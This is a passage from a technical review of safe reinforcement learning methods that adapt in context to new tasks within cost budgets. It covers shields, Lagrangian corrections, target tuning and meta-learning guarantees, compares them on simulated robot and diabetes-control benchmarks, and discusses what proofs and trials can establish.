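Moeini and colleagues rely on experiments for that. In SafeDarkRoom, Point and Car, they used the centre-to-edge split. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the speed limits were new but within the training range. Each result is an average over 100 budgets, drawn from 1 to 10 in SafeDarkRoom, 10 to 50 in Point and Car, and 0 to 5 in the velocity tasks.

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. The comparison methods did worse:

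- Safe AD, which imitates the learning histories of a safe RL algorithm and receives a target return and a cost budget, improved more slowly in SafeDarkRoom. In Point and Car its return rose but its cost did not fall, and in Ant its cost rose while its return fell.
- MAML with a cost penalty, a version of model-agnostic meta-learning, did not achieve both high return and low cost in any environment.
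- SafeMeta, a safe meta-learning method with a theoretical guarantee of its own, earned higher returns in the velocity tasks but did not reduce its violations.

The last two methods update their weights in each new task but choose actions without the history of earlier episodes. The result is unsurprising, because remembering where the obstacles were should help a lot in these tasks.

Memory may also explain part of SCARED's lead over Safe AD. SCARED's context held 1,500 steps, enough for every episode in a test. Safe AD's held 100 steps in SafeDarkRoom and 200 elsewhere, or about three full-length episodes, so it forgot obstacles it had hit earlier. Moeini and colleagues found that longer contexts made Safe AD worse. They suggest that learning from logs makes it harder to connect an action with consequences many steps later. SCARED also needed fewer steps of interaction in SafeDarkRoom,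 about 1 million compared with 4 million for Safe AD, including the collection of Safe AD's data.

SCARED also responded to the budget. It earned more reward when the budget was larger, and its highest episode cost followed the budget closely. Moeini and colleagues report that nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. Many of the tests could still include an occasional violation, because each test has 20 or 50 episodes and a single violation leaves nearly all of them within the limit. A falling cost curve also implies that costs are highest in the early episodes, which are the hardest for a safe ICRL method to control.

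According to the paper's impact statement, the method needs a cost signal and a suitable budget, does not remove the risk from hazards that nobody has modelled, and should operate alongside human oversight.

### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED's policy receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing checks its actions before it takes them. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check, called a shield.

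One network condenses the history and the current state into a vector $z_t$, the latent state. Four cost critics then estimate how much cost will follow each action, and the shield uses the highest estimate, $\hat{Q}(z_t,a)$, to reduce the danger of underestimating. With $B_t$ as the remaining budget, the margin of an action is

$$m_t(a) = B_t - \hat{Q}(z_t, a).$$

A negative margin means that the action will probably lead to overspending. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by

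$$\exp\big(-\max(0,\,-m_t(a))\big)$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For continuous actions, it samples eight candidates from the policy and chooses among them with these weights. All the networks stay fixed in the new task, and the estimates change only because the history grows.

Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the policy chooses among three routes:

| Route | Policy's probability | Predicted cost | Probability after the shield |
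|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 60% | 4 | 17% |
| Main path | 30% | 2 | 62% |
| Detour | 10% | 1 | 21% |

The shield makes the shortcut much less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the critics predicted that all three routes would exceed the budget by the same amount, the weights would cancel and the robot would follow its original policy. Kwon and colleagues also tested a hard shield, which allows only actions with a margin of at least zero and, if there are none, picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. It performed about the same as the soft shield in most environments, but they preferred the soft shield because it is less sensitive to errors near the threshold.

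The table compares SCARED with and without the shield. For Point and Car, the costs leave out the early episodes, before the shielded model had the lower cost.

| Environment | Return, SCARED | Return, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
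| Point, later episodes | higher with shield early on | | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| Car, later episodes | higher with shield early on | | 2.95 | 2.37 |

In SafeDarkRoom and Ant, the shield improved both return and cost. The return had room to rise in SafeDarkRoom because SCARED was too cautious there. With a budget near 1, SCARED's total return stayed below 10, while the shielded model's exceeded 40. The gain may not come from the filter alone, because the extra networks train together with the policy and one of their losses changes the encoder that the policy uses.

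In HalfCheetah, the shield reduced the cost by 81% and the return by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that poor predictions made the shield too pessimistic there. The error in predicting the next latent state was 0.046, compared with less than 0.01 in the other four environments.

Point and Car are the most informative cases for safety. The shielded model had a higher cost than SCARED at first, and its cost was lower only from the third episode in Point and the second in Car. In a separate test that covered a range of budgets and counted all the episodes, its average cost was only 2.1% lower in Point and 1.0% lower in Car. The higher cost at the start therefore offset most of the later reduction.

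This is consistent with the shield paper's objective, which, unlike SCARED's, limits the average cost over all $K$ episodes, so a model can exceed the budget early and compensate later. By that standard, the shielded model met most budgets, except those near zero. Someone who cares about the first crossing of a wet floor would want SCARED's stricter constraint.

### A bound made of error terms

Kwon and colleagues also prove a bound on how the margin changes from one step to the next. If the robot takes action $a_t$, the best margin available at the next step satisfies

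$$\max_{a'} m_{t+1}(a') \ \ge\ m_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon .$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the critics' estimate falls short of the immediate cost plus the estimated cost from the predicted next state. The bound assumes that the error in predicting the next latent state is at most $\varepsilon$, and that the critics' estimates change by at most $L$ times the change in the latent state. If these errors are small and the present action's estimated cost is well below the limit, at least one action at the next step will also have an estimated cost within the limit.

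Adding up the steps gives a bound for a whole episode. If the first step offers an action with a margin of at least zero, the overspend is at most

$$\sum_t \big(\Delta_t + L\varepsilon + g_t\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the difference in predicted cost between the chosen action and the cheapest candidate. This last term is there because the soft shield often chooses something other than the cheapest action.

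The bound is loose in practice. In SafeDarkRoom, Kwon and colleagues measured a prediction error of 0.00252 and a local estimate of 228.8 for $L$. If these figures held at every step, $L\varepsilon$ would be about 0.58 per step, or 17 over a 30-step episode. That is more than the largest budget in that environment, 15, even before adding the other two error terms. Kwon and colleagues write that their analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety", meaning safety when the shield's choices determine which states come next.

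### A teacher that searches within a budget

Safe AD's poor results in these comparisons may be partly due to its training data. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learning history of a safe RL algorithm is poor training data for this purpose. It shows a policy improving under one fixed cost limit, but includes no examples of how to search an unknown room at low cost or how to act differently when little budget remains.

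They replace the algorithm with a teacher that searches until a particular event occurs, then exploits what it has found.

In DarkRoom, the event is the first reward. Until then, the teacher tries a new move with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{B}{B_{\max}},$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ the largest budget in the range, here 15. Otherwise it waits, though never more than twice in a row. With the full 15 left it always tries something new, and with 3 left it does so 28% of the time. It never repeats a move that cost something. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest path it knows to be free of obstacles.

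In the velocity tasks, the event is the first cost. The teacher runs a little faster every 25 steps until it exceeds the hidden limit, then drops back to the last safe speed. If enough budget remains, it later tries speeds in between to locate the limit more precisely.

The teacher decides only from observations, rewards and costs that the student also receives, so imitating it should avoid the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. However, someone has to program the teacher's search and switching event for each environment, which requires knowing in advance what kind of hazard to expect.

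The teacher isn't perfectly safe either. Its stronger form went over budget in 5.0% of DarkRoom episodes and 12.7% of Car episodes. A weaker form, which supplies half of the training histories, went over budget in 33.4% of Car episodes.

Kwon and colleagues collected one set of histories with the budget always at its maximum and another with budgets drawn from the whole range. To compare them, they divided the possible combinations of return-to-go and remaining budget into a grid of 400 cells. In DarkRoom, the fixed-budget histories covered 179 cells and the varied-budget histories covered all 400.

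The varied budgets helped in DarkRoom. Safe AD's final return was 0.167 higher than with fixed budgets, its average cost was about 0.8 lower, and it went over budget 8.5 percentage points less often. Results were mixed in Point and Car, where returns almost doubled but Safe AD's cost rose. Part of the benefit may come simply from training conditions that match the test, since a model trained only with the largest starting budget has never begun an episode with a small one.

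### Raising the price of cost between episodes

Even with better data, Safe AD can respond to an expensive episode only in ways it has learned from its teacher. Kwon and colleagues therefore add an explicit correction called A-Lag, short for action-level Lagrangian. It uses a small extra network that predicts the immediate cost $\hat{c}(a)$ of each action, and changes the policy $\pi$ to

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat{c}(a)} .$$

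A-Lag changes its multiplier during the test itself, not during training, and leaves the trained weights alone. The multiplier starts at zero in each new task, and after every episode it becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\, \frac{C(\tau_k) - \kappa}{B_{\max}},$$

with limits at zero and at a maximum chosen on training tasks. In DarkRoom the step size $\eta$ is 1. If an episode with a budget of 5 costs 8, the multiplier rises by 0.2. An action whose predicted cost is one unit higher than another's then loses 18% of its relative probability. (One unit is the standard deviation of the step cost in the training data.)

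The multiplier starts at zero, so it gives no protection in the first episode. A-Lag also accounts for only the next step, so it would not penalise a robot for accelerating on dry floor towards a wet patch. The shield instead compares the whole predicted future cost with the remaining budget.

Proposition 1 in the A-Lag paper describes the effect of the multiplier. If the history in the context stays the same, then

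$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\lambda}[\hat{c}(a)] = -\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_\lambda}\big(\hat{c}(a)\big) \le 0 .$$

A higher multiplier therefore never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. Kwon and colleagues warn that it may still raise the actual cost of an episode, because different actions lead to a different history, and that it doesn't guarantee that the model meets its budget. When they fixed the multiplier at various values in Point and Car, violations were sometimes more frequent at higher values.

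### How often and by how much

Earlier work on safe ICRL mainly measured average cost. Kwon and colleagues add the violation rate, which is the share of episodes over budget, and the excess cost, which is the average overspend with zero for episodes within budget. The two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - \kappa)] = P(C > \kappa)\ \mathbb{E}[C - \kappa \mid C > \kappa].$$

The excess cost is the violation rate multiplied by the average size of a violation. A method can reduce one of these while increasing the other.

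The tests used a larger DarkRoom (a 13 by 13 grid with 50 obstacles) and new versions of the other four environments. All three models in the table learned from the teacher with varied budgets. Return is the average over the last three episodes. In Point and Car, this is the share of those episodes that reached the goal. The other columns cover all episodes.

| Environment | Method | Return | Average cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
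|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | Safe AD | 0.894 | 3.85 | 0.229 | 0.60 |
| | A-Lag | 0.832 | 3.45 | 0.180 | 0.39 |
| | CDT | 0.010 | 2.14 | 0.108 | 0.43 |
| Point | Safe AD | 0.173 | 10.04 | 0.139 | 4.2 |
| | A-Lag | 0.164 | 9.69 | 0.137 | 3.9 |
| | CDT | 0.326 | 16.98 | 0.195 | 8.5 |
| Car | Safe AD | 0.489 | 14.77 | 0.207 | 5.8 |
| | A-Lag | 0.461 | 11.80 | 0.164 | 4.0 |
| | CDT | 0.468 | 20.97 | 0.270 | 9.5 |
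| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 0.123 | 2.5 |
| | A-Lag | 218.5 | 3.59 | 0.158 | 2.0 |
| | CDT | 284.9 | 22.06 | 0.239 | 20.2 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 0.356 | 2.2 |
| | A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 0.184 | 2.2 |
| | CDT | 387.0 | 43.24 | 0.364 | 40.5 |

Average cost alone would be misleading here. Budgets in Ant ranged from 0 to 15 and averaged 7.5. Safe AD's average cost of 5.55 was below that average, but more than a third of its episodes exceeded their own budgets.

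A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but it never improved both the violation rate and the return in the same environment. In Ant, it roughly halved the violation rate but reduced the return by 18%. Its violations there averaged 12 over budget, compared with 6 for Safe AD, so the excess cost stayed about the same. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag went over budget more often but by less each time, about 13 compared with 20 for Safe AD. Which method is safer depends on whether one large violation is worse than several small ones.

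CDT is the most extreme example. Its violation rate in Ant was almost the same as Safe AD's, but its excess cost was about 19 times as high, which works out at an average of 111 over budget per violation. In DarkRoom it had the lowest violation rate of the three, but it almost never found the goal. This version of CDT receives its return and cost targets once, at the front of the context, while the original receives them at every step. Kwon and colleagues also didn't tune it separately, so the original design might do better.

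### How much the multiplier contributes

A-Lag and Safe AD are separately trained networks, so a difference between their results can come from A-Lag's multiplier or from chance variation in training. Kwon and colleagues also ran the A-Lag network with its multiplier held at zero. It then has the same design and policy training as Safe AD, so any difference between the two comes from chance variation in training.

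| Environment | Violation rate, Safe AD | A-Lag network, multiplier at zero | A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.180 |
| Point | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
| Car | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.164 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.158 |
| Ant | 0.356 | 0.210 | 0.184 |

Most of the improvement in Ant, from 0.356 to 0.210, occurred before the multiplier had any effect, as did the deterioration in HalfCheetah. The multiplier lowered the violation rate in every environment, by 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points, but in Ant it also raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08 and the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23.

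The other comparisons average only three training runs, so chance variation this large means they should be read with care. A-Lag's average cost was below Safe AD's in all three runs in Car and Ant, and in two of three elsewhere. The result also depended on the data. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of histories from the stronger teacher, A-Lag had the lower average cost in 16 of 25 combinations of environment and share. In Ant, with histories from only the weaker teacher, A-Lag's cost was 18.95 and Safe AD's was 6.15.

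A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost fell after the first episode in every environment. The model learns from its costs, but the first episode, when A-Lag's multiplier is always zero, remains the most dangerous.

### Three studies from one group

Overlapping teams at the University of Virginia developed SCARED, the shield and A-Lag, and also designed the benchmarks. The A-Lag paper's review of related work names no safe ICRL method from another group. Other groups' methods for related problems either update the model's weights in the new task, like SafeMeta, or supply a demonstration, like CoPDT.

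The three methods also lack a common test. Kwon and colleagues left SCARED and the shield out of the A-Lag experiments because both need online pretraining, while A-Lag learns from fixed histories. That is reasonable for a study of algorithm distillation, but it leaves anyone choosing a method without a direct comparison. The published figures aren't directly comparable, since the A-Lag study used a larger grid and a wider range of budgets in the velocity tasks. The main results for SCARED and the shield don't include violation rates or excess costs, so a user can't tell from them how often a single episode would exceed its budget.

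## What a safety guarantee would require

A safety guarantee is a proved bound on cost or violations, with stated assumptions and a stated set of tasks. Test results only describe what a model did on the tasks tested, but a guarantee can also cover untested tasks, such as a robot moving through a room it hasn't entered before.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a supplier promises that a robot "stays within a budget of 1" in new rooms. This could mean several things.

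A safety guarantee could limit the expected cost of an episode, as a CMDP does, which would still allow an occasional high-cost episode. It could limit the probability that an episode exceeds the budget, without limiting the size of the excess. Or it could limit the cost at every step, for example by ruling out any contact with a wet patch.

A safety guarantee must also specify the set of tasks it covers. A cost limit that holds in every task is much stronger than a limit on the average across tasks. For example, if each task is a different room, a robot with an average cost of 1 over ten rooms may incur a cost of 10 in one room and none in the others. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the average over tasks, which become tighter as the tasks become more similar.

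A guarantee would also need to state whether it covers only the policy that results from adaptation or every policy the robot uses while adapting. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that an earlier method by Cho and Sun guarantees a safe policy after adaptation but doesn't address safe exploration during it.

Finally, a safety guarantee depends on assumptions and needs a proof or a test to support it. The table sorts the earlier results on prompted models by these parts of a guarantee.

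| Result | Quantity | Tasks | Period | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCARED, Theorem 1 | expected cost of each episode | training tasks, averaged | during adaptation | training reaches a fixed point |
| Shield added to SCARED | excess cost of an episode | any task that meets the condition | during adaptation | small errors in predicted states and costs |
| A-Lag, Proposition 1 | predicted cost of the next action | any task | one step | the history stays the same |
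| Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, applied to cost | expected cost above the target | the logged task | after training | little randomness, and a log that covers the target |
| CDT, CoPDT and CORMA | average cost in tests | the tasks tested | after training | no proof |

None of these gives a usable limit in advance for an unseen task. The shield's condition could hold in a new room, but nobody can measure its prediction errors there until the robot has acted.

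Better training wouldn't close this gap. If a network is optimal over all the training rooms, changing its actions only for inputs that never occur in those rooms leaves its training reward and cost the same. The altered network is therefore also optimal, and a theorem about optimal training applies to both. But in a room outside the training range, one may stop at a wet patch while the other drives through it. Such a theorem doesn't establish that a network will extrapolate sensibly, although real networks often do.

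Like DPT's regret bound, a theorem about cost can cover new mixtures of familiar tasks, but not tasks that had no chance of appearing in training. If no task is more than three times as likely at test time as in training, the average cost at test time is at most three times the training average.

### Tuning the targets on one task

In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) prove a safety result for a constrained decision transformer (CDT) during deployment. They observe that a CDT's actual cost often differs from its cost target. It is too high in some tasks, needlessly low in others, and in some it can be either, depending on the target. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), keeps the trained network fixed and searches for a pair of targets $z = (R, G)$, one for return and one for cost, that works in practice.

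1. The user supplies one pair of targets known to keep the expected cost within the budget $b$.
2. The robot runs some episodes with these targets, and a program records the average return and cost.
3. The program fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and gives a margin of uncertainty at every point.
4. The program adds a pair $z'$ to the safe set if some pair $z$ already in the set satisfies $u(z) + L\,d(z,z') \le b$. Here $u(z)$ is the upper confidence limit on the cost at $z$, $d$ is the distance between the pairs, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which cost can change with the targets.
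5. The robot tries the most uncertain safe pair that could enlarge the set, and the loop returns to step 2. Once little uncertainty remains, the program looks for the pair with the highest return instead.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\Delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget for every pair the robot tries, where the user chooses $\Delta$. The guarantee therefore covers the tuning period as well as later use.

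The proof requires the Gaussian process to be a sound model of the true cost. To justify this, Wachi and colleagues show that the gap between target and actual returns behaves like a smooth random function that shrinks as the log grows. That result assumes nearly deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover the shortcut, which has a one-in-ten chance of a slip. PLS still offers some protection there, because it measures the cost the robot incurs instead of relying on the labels in the log.

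The guarantee needs a safe starting pair. The paper calls this a mild assumption because a user can choose low targets, but a low target for cost doesn't ensure a low cost when the log contains lucky episodes. The user therefore needs other evidence that the starting pair is safe.

In nine simulated tasks with a cost budget of 20, PLS kept its average cost within the budget every time. Plain CDT exceeded it in two tasks, by 12% and 123%, and PLS earned only slightly less reward in those tasks (0.59 instead of 0.60, and 0.41 instead of 0.47). Each of the five explicit constraint methods went over budget in at least one task, though PLS had the advantage of testing its targets in the environment. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may still occur, because an accurate Gaussian process isn't always feasible.

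All of this applies to only one task. In a new room, the same targets may lead to a different cost, so the user would have to repeat the measurements to find a pair of targets known to be safe there.

### Two rooms that look the same

No choice of targets can supply information that the input lacks. Suppose a robot may be in room A or room B. Each has a left door and a right door, and both doors lead to the goal. In room A a hazard with a cost of 10 lies behind the left door, and in room B it lies behind the right door. The user wants a guarantee that the expected cost of each episode is at most 1. The argument has four premises:

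1. The model's input, including its prompt, is the same in both rooms until the robot goes through a door.
2. The model's choice depends only on this input and on chance.
3. The guarantee covers both rooms, so the limit must hold in each.
4. The doors are the only ways to the goal, and the robot can't look behind them first.

Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the robot goes left or right in its first episode. By the first two premises, they are the same in both rooms. The expected cost is $10\,p_L$ in room A and $10\,p_R$ in room B, so

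$$p_L \le 0.1, \qquad p_R \le 0.1, \qquad p_L + p_R \le 0.2 .$$

The robot therefore reaches the goal in at most 20% of first episodes, and does so without harm in at most 10%. In the rest, it has to stay where it is.

After one crossing, a robot's history shows which door is safe, so it can use that door in later episodes. Imagine 100 robots, each in its own copy of room A, that explore as fast as the limit allows. In every episode, 20 of them cross for the first time, and 10 of these hit the hazard. Robots that have crossed before use the safe door and incur no cost. The average cost is $10 \times 10 / 100 = 1$, which is exactly the limit. After five episodes every robot has found the safe door, but 50 of the 100 have had an accident, even though the expected cost of each episode stayed within the limit.

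The numbers depend on how common hazards are. If only one of ten doors had a hazard behind it, a robot could choose at random and stay within the budget.

### Ways around the argument

Prior knowledge helps when hazards follow a pattern. If the hazard was behind the left door in 95% of the training rooms, a robot that always goes right in its first episode has an average cost of 0.5. This strategy gives up the third premise, because the limit holds only on average and the robot still hits the hazard in one room in twenty. It also relies on new rooms following the same pattern. If 20% of them have the hazard on the right, the average cost of a first episode rises to 2.

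A safe fallback keeps the cost down but doesn't by itself get the robot to the goal. Staying at the start is a fallback in both rooms, but it earns no reward. A third route known to be safe would solve the problem, since the robot would no longer need either door.

A larger budget also raises the limit on success. With a budget of $\kappa$, the robot can reach the goal with probability at most $2\kappa/10$, so a budget of 5 lets it pick a door at random every time. It then hits the hazard in half of its first episodes, which the user has accepted.

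Richer prompts are the most useful remedy. Someone who knows the room would demonstrate the safe door, so the prompts for the two rooms would differ. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of prompts for rooms A and B. The first-episode success rate is then at most $0.2 + d$. For example, if a short segment shows the choice of door in 30% of cases and otherwise looks the same in both rooms, the limit is 50%. Prompt-CDT had trouble with short prompts for the same reason, since they rarely contained a costly step.

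Explicit constraint methods face the same limit, because the argument doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. If each door was dangerous in half of the training rooms, a Lagrange multiplier penalises both doors equally. A shield predicts the same cost for a given door in both rooms, so it must either block both doors or let the robot risk opening the dangerous one. FISOR, which aims for no violations, would have to avoid both doors. Retraining on the new room's true costs would help, but only because those costs reveal where the hazard is.

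### Starting from a policy that is safe everywhere

SafeMeta relies on both a safe fallback and knowledge of the task. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, first train one starting policy, called the meta-policy, that meets the cost limit in every task of a family. Among such policies, training looks for the one that earns the most reward, on average over the tasks, after a single adaptation step. With one kind of cost, this step changes the policy to

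$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\Big(f(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[A_r(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the meta-policy's score for an action. $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost the action leads to than the meta-policy's average behaviour in the new task. The number $u$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and a larger $\eta$ makes the step smaller.

If the policy before the step is safe and the step is small enough, the new policy is also safe and earns more reward. The robot can repeat the step from the new policy. Xu and Zhu call this anytime safety because the guarantee covers every policy used during adaptation.

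Strict safety requires giving up some reward. The theorem contains a term $B$ that depends on the family of tasks and grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If training lets the meta-policy exceed the limit by $B$, the adapted policies earn almost as much reward as the best safe policy, but may exceed the limit by up to $B$. If training allows no excess, every adapted policy is safe, but the theorem's reward guarantee is only relative to a policy that stays $B$ below the limit.

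The harder condition concerns $A_r$ and $A_c$, which describe the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour note that SafeMeta's guarantee assumes the test task is known. In the two-door example, the adaptation step would need the cost of going left in this room. This may be why SafeMeta didn't reduce its violations in Moeini and colleagues' tests, where the speed limit was hidden.

Ni and Kamgarpour drop this assumption. In simulation, their method collects policies that are each nearly optimal for one training task, and records the return and cost to expect from each. It also learns one policy $\pi_s$ that is safe in all of the tasks. In the real task, it runs a mixture

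$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_l ,$$

where $\pi_l$ is the candidate with the highest predicted return. At the start of each episode, the program picks one of the two policies at random and follows it to the end. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero, and its first increase is small enough to keep the mixture within the limit even if the candidate is as bad as possible. If the measured averages agree with the predictions, the weight grows. If they don't, the program discards the candidate and tries another.

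In the two-door example, $\pi_s$ stays at the start and the first candidate might go left. With a budget of 1 and a hazard of 10, the weight can be at most 0.1, the same limit as before, until the robot has learned more. The method gives a safe schedule for exploring, but it can't make the first episode more successful.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the robot uses in a new task has an expected cost within the limit. The task must come from the training distribution, and some policy must be safe in every task by a margin $\xi$. They also prove that, for the hardest task distributions, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer trials. Halving the margin at least quadruples the number of trials required.

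With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 1, the guarantee requires nearly every possible new task to lie within 0.00065 of a training task. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in any reward, cost or transition distribution. Even if 100 tasks were enough to cover the distribution, a 95% guarantee would require initially sampling about 95 million. The experiment used a 7 by 7 grid, where the method stayed safe and learned faster than the alternatives.

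*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) replaces expected cost with a safety value, the probability of staying out of unsafe regions forever. The method computes this value from the robot's physical state and its belief about which task it is in. If rooms A and B are equally likely, each door has a safety value of 0.5 and staying put has a value of 1, so the robot's uncertainty about the room makes both doors less safe than staying put. Li and colleagues prove that the exact safety value satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates its value now to its value one step later, so a network can learn it. The robot's safety in a new task still depends on how accurate the learned values are.

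### A shield with a margin for error

The uncertainty is of a different kind in Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. The robot can observe where the obstacles are, but it doesn't know the gravity, friction, damping, mass or inertia, which change from one episode to the next. To predict its next state, it combines $k$ pretrained networks $g_i$:

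$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

A program fits the coefficients $b_i$ to the robot's observed movements by least squares. The policy receives these coefficients as input, so it adapts to the robot's past movements without changing its weights, much as a prompted model adapts to its prompt.

Before each risky step, a shield samples several actions from the policy and gives each one a score,

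$$\nu(\hat{s}_{t+1}) - 2L\,\Gamma_t .$$

The function $\nu$ is positive in safe states and could, for example, be the distance to the edge of the nearest obstacle. $L$ limits how fast $\nu$ can change, and $\Gamma_t$ is an allowance for prediction error. The shield chooses at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score.

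The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets error margins from past errors. With 100 past errors and an accepted failure rate $\delta$ of 2%, the allowance is the 99th smallest error. If the next error could equally well have come at any point in the sequence, it has at least a 98% chance of falling within the allowance. A robot breaks this condition when it moves from a dry floor to a wet one. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the allowance as new errors arrive, but it adjusts only after the first large errors have occurred.

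Their theorem assumes that each prediction error stays within the allowance with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the long run, the share of costly steps is then at most

$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how often the shield can choose a safe action. If it always can, the limit is $\delta$. If it never can, the limit is 1, which any policy satisfies. Even in the best case, a $\delta$ of 2% permits an average of 20 costly steps per 1,000. The paper states that guaranteeing $\bar{\epsilon}=0$ would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

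The theorem covers parameters drawn from the training distribution, but the experiments also tested parameters outside it. Training used values between 0.3 and 1.7, and the tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. The shield, together with a training objective that discourages costly actions, kept cost rates low and returns competitive in all four kinds of task. Two of the explicit constraint methods also kept costs low but had lower returns. The others gave more variable results, although all of them received the true hidden parameters. This is good evidence of extrapolation to new dynamics when the robot can see the hazards. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people rely on the probabilities outside the method's assumptions.

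### From one patient to nine others

People with diabetes respond differently to insulin, so a controller that is safe for one patient may not be safe for another. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated patients to test whether safety learned in training carries over to other patients. The controller recommends insulin doses and meals without observing the patient's underlying physiology. They trained policies with eight explicit constraint methods, including two with Lagrange multipliers, separately for three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others without further training.

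The main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A risk index also penalised dangerous highs and lows. The training requirements were more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5.

Seven of the eight methods met both requirements on average for the training patients, but none met either requirement for the unseen patients. Time in range for these seven methods fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, from 83–89% to 74–78%, and their risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth method, PCPO, had less than 40% of time in range for both groups.

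This is direct evidence that a constraint enforced in training can fail after a shift. The test was severe, though, because a policy trained on one patient has seen no variation between patients. Training on a range of patients might have narrowed the gap. The test episodes also lasted seven days, compared with one day in training, so small errors had more time to accumulate.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng then added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose for up to two hours after a recommendation. The predictor uses the patient's recent history to adapt to them. The shield penalises an action if predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, a margin of 10 above the danger limit of 70.

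The theorem behind this assumes that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the prediction period. If the shield permits only actions with predicted glucose of at least $70+\varepsilon$, true glucose stays at or above 70 with at least the same probability. The predictor's mean error was 2.82 mg/dL, but the guarantee depends on how often it overestimates by more than 10 mg/dL.

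The working shield also differs from the one in the theorem. It makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them. It also stops its predictive checks when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there caused repeated unnecessary corrections. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply in the range where low glucose becomes dangerous. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

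Even so, the shield raised the number of combinations of method and treatment that met both requirements on average from 2 to 14, out of 24. In type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, it raised one Lagrangian method's time in range from 79% to 93%. It helped little where the original policy was poor, since it can only choose among actions the policy proposes. For patients without a pump, it made glucose levels more variable with three of the methods. Kwon, Lamp and Feng add that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

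### What testing can establish

Without a usable proof, a user can estimate a violation rate from trials. Suppose a robot completes 300 independent trials with no violation. If its true violation rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The user can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For $n$ trials without a violation, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

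A limit on how often violations happen does not limit how large they are. If the worst possible episode has a cost of 1,000, a violation rate of 1% could add 10 to the average cost.

The trials must also match the claim. If the claim concerns new rooms, each trial needs a newly drawn room. Thirty clean episodes in each of ten rooms count as only ten trials, and a robot that is unsafe in a quarter of all rooms could still produce that result. For a model that learns from its own history, each trial should start with an empty context, because the first episode is often the most dangerous. The result applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the trials. In the diabetes study, more days with the training patient would have given a more precise estimate for that patient but no information about the other nine.

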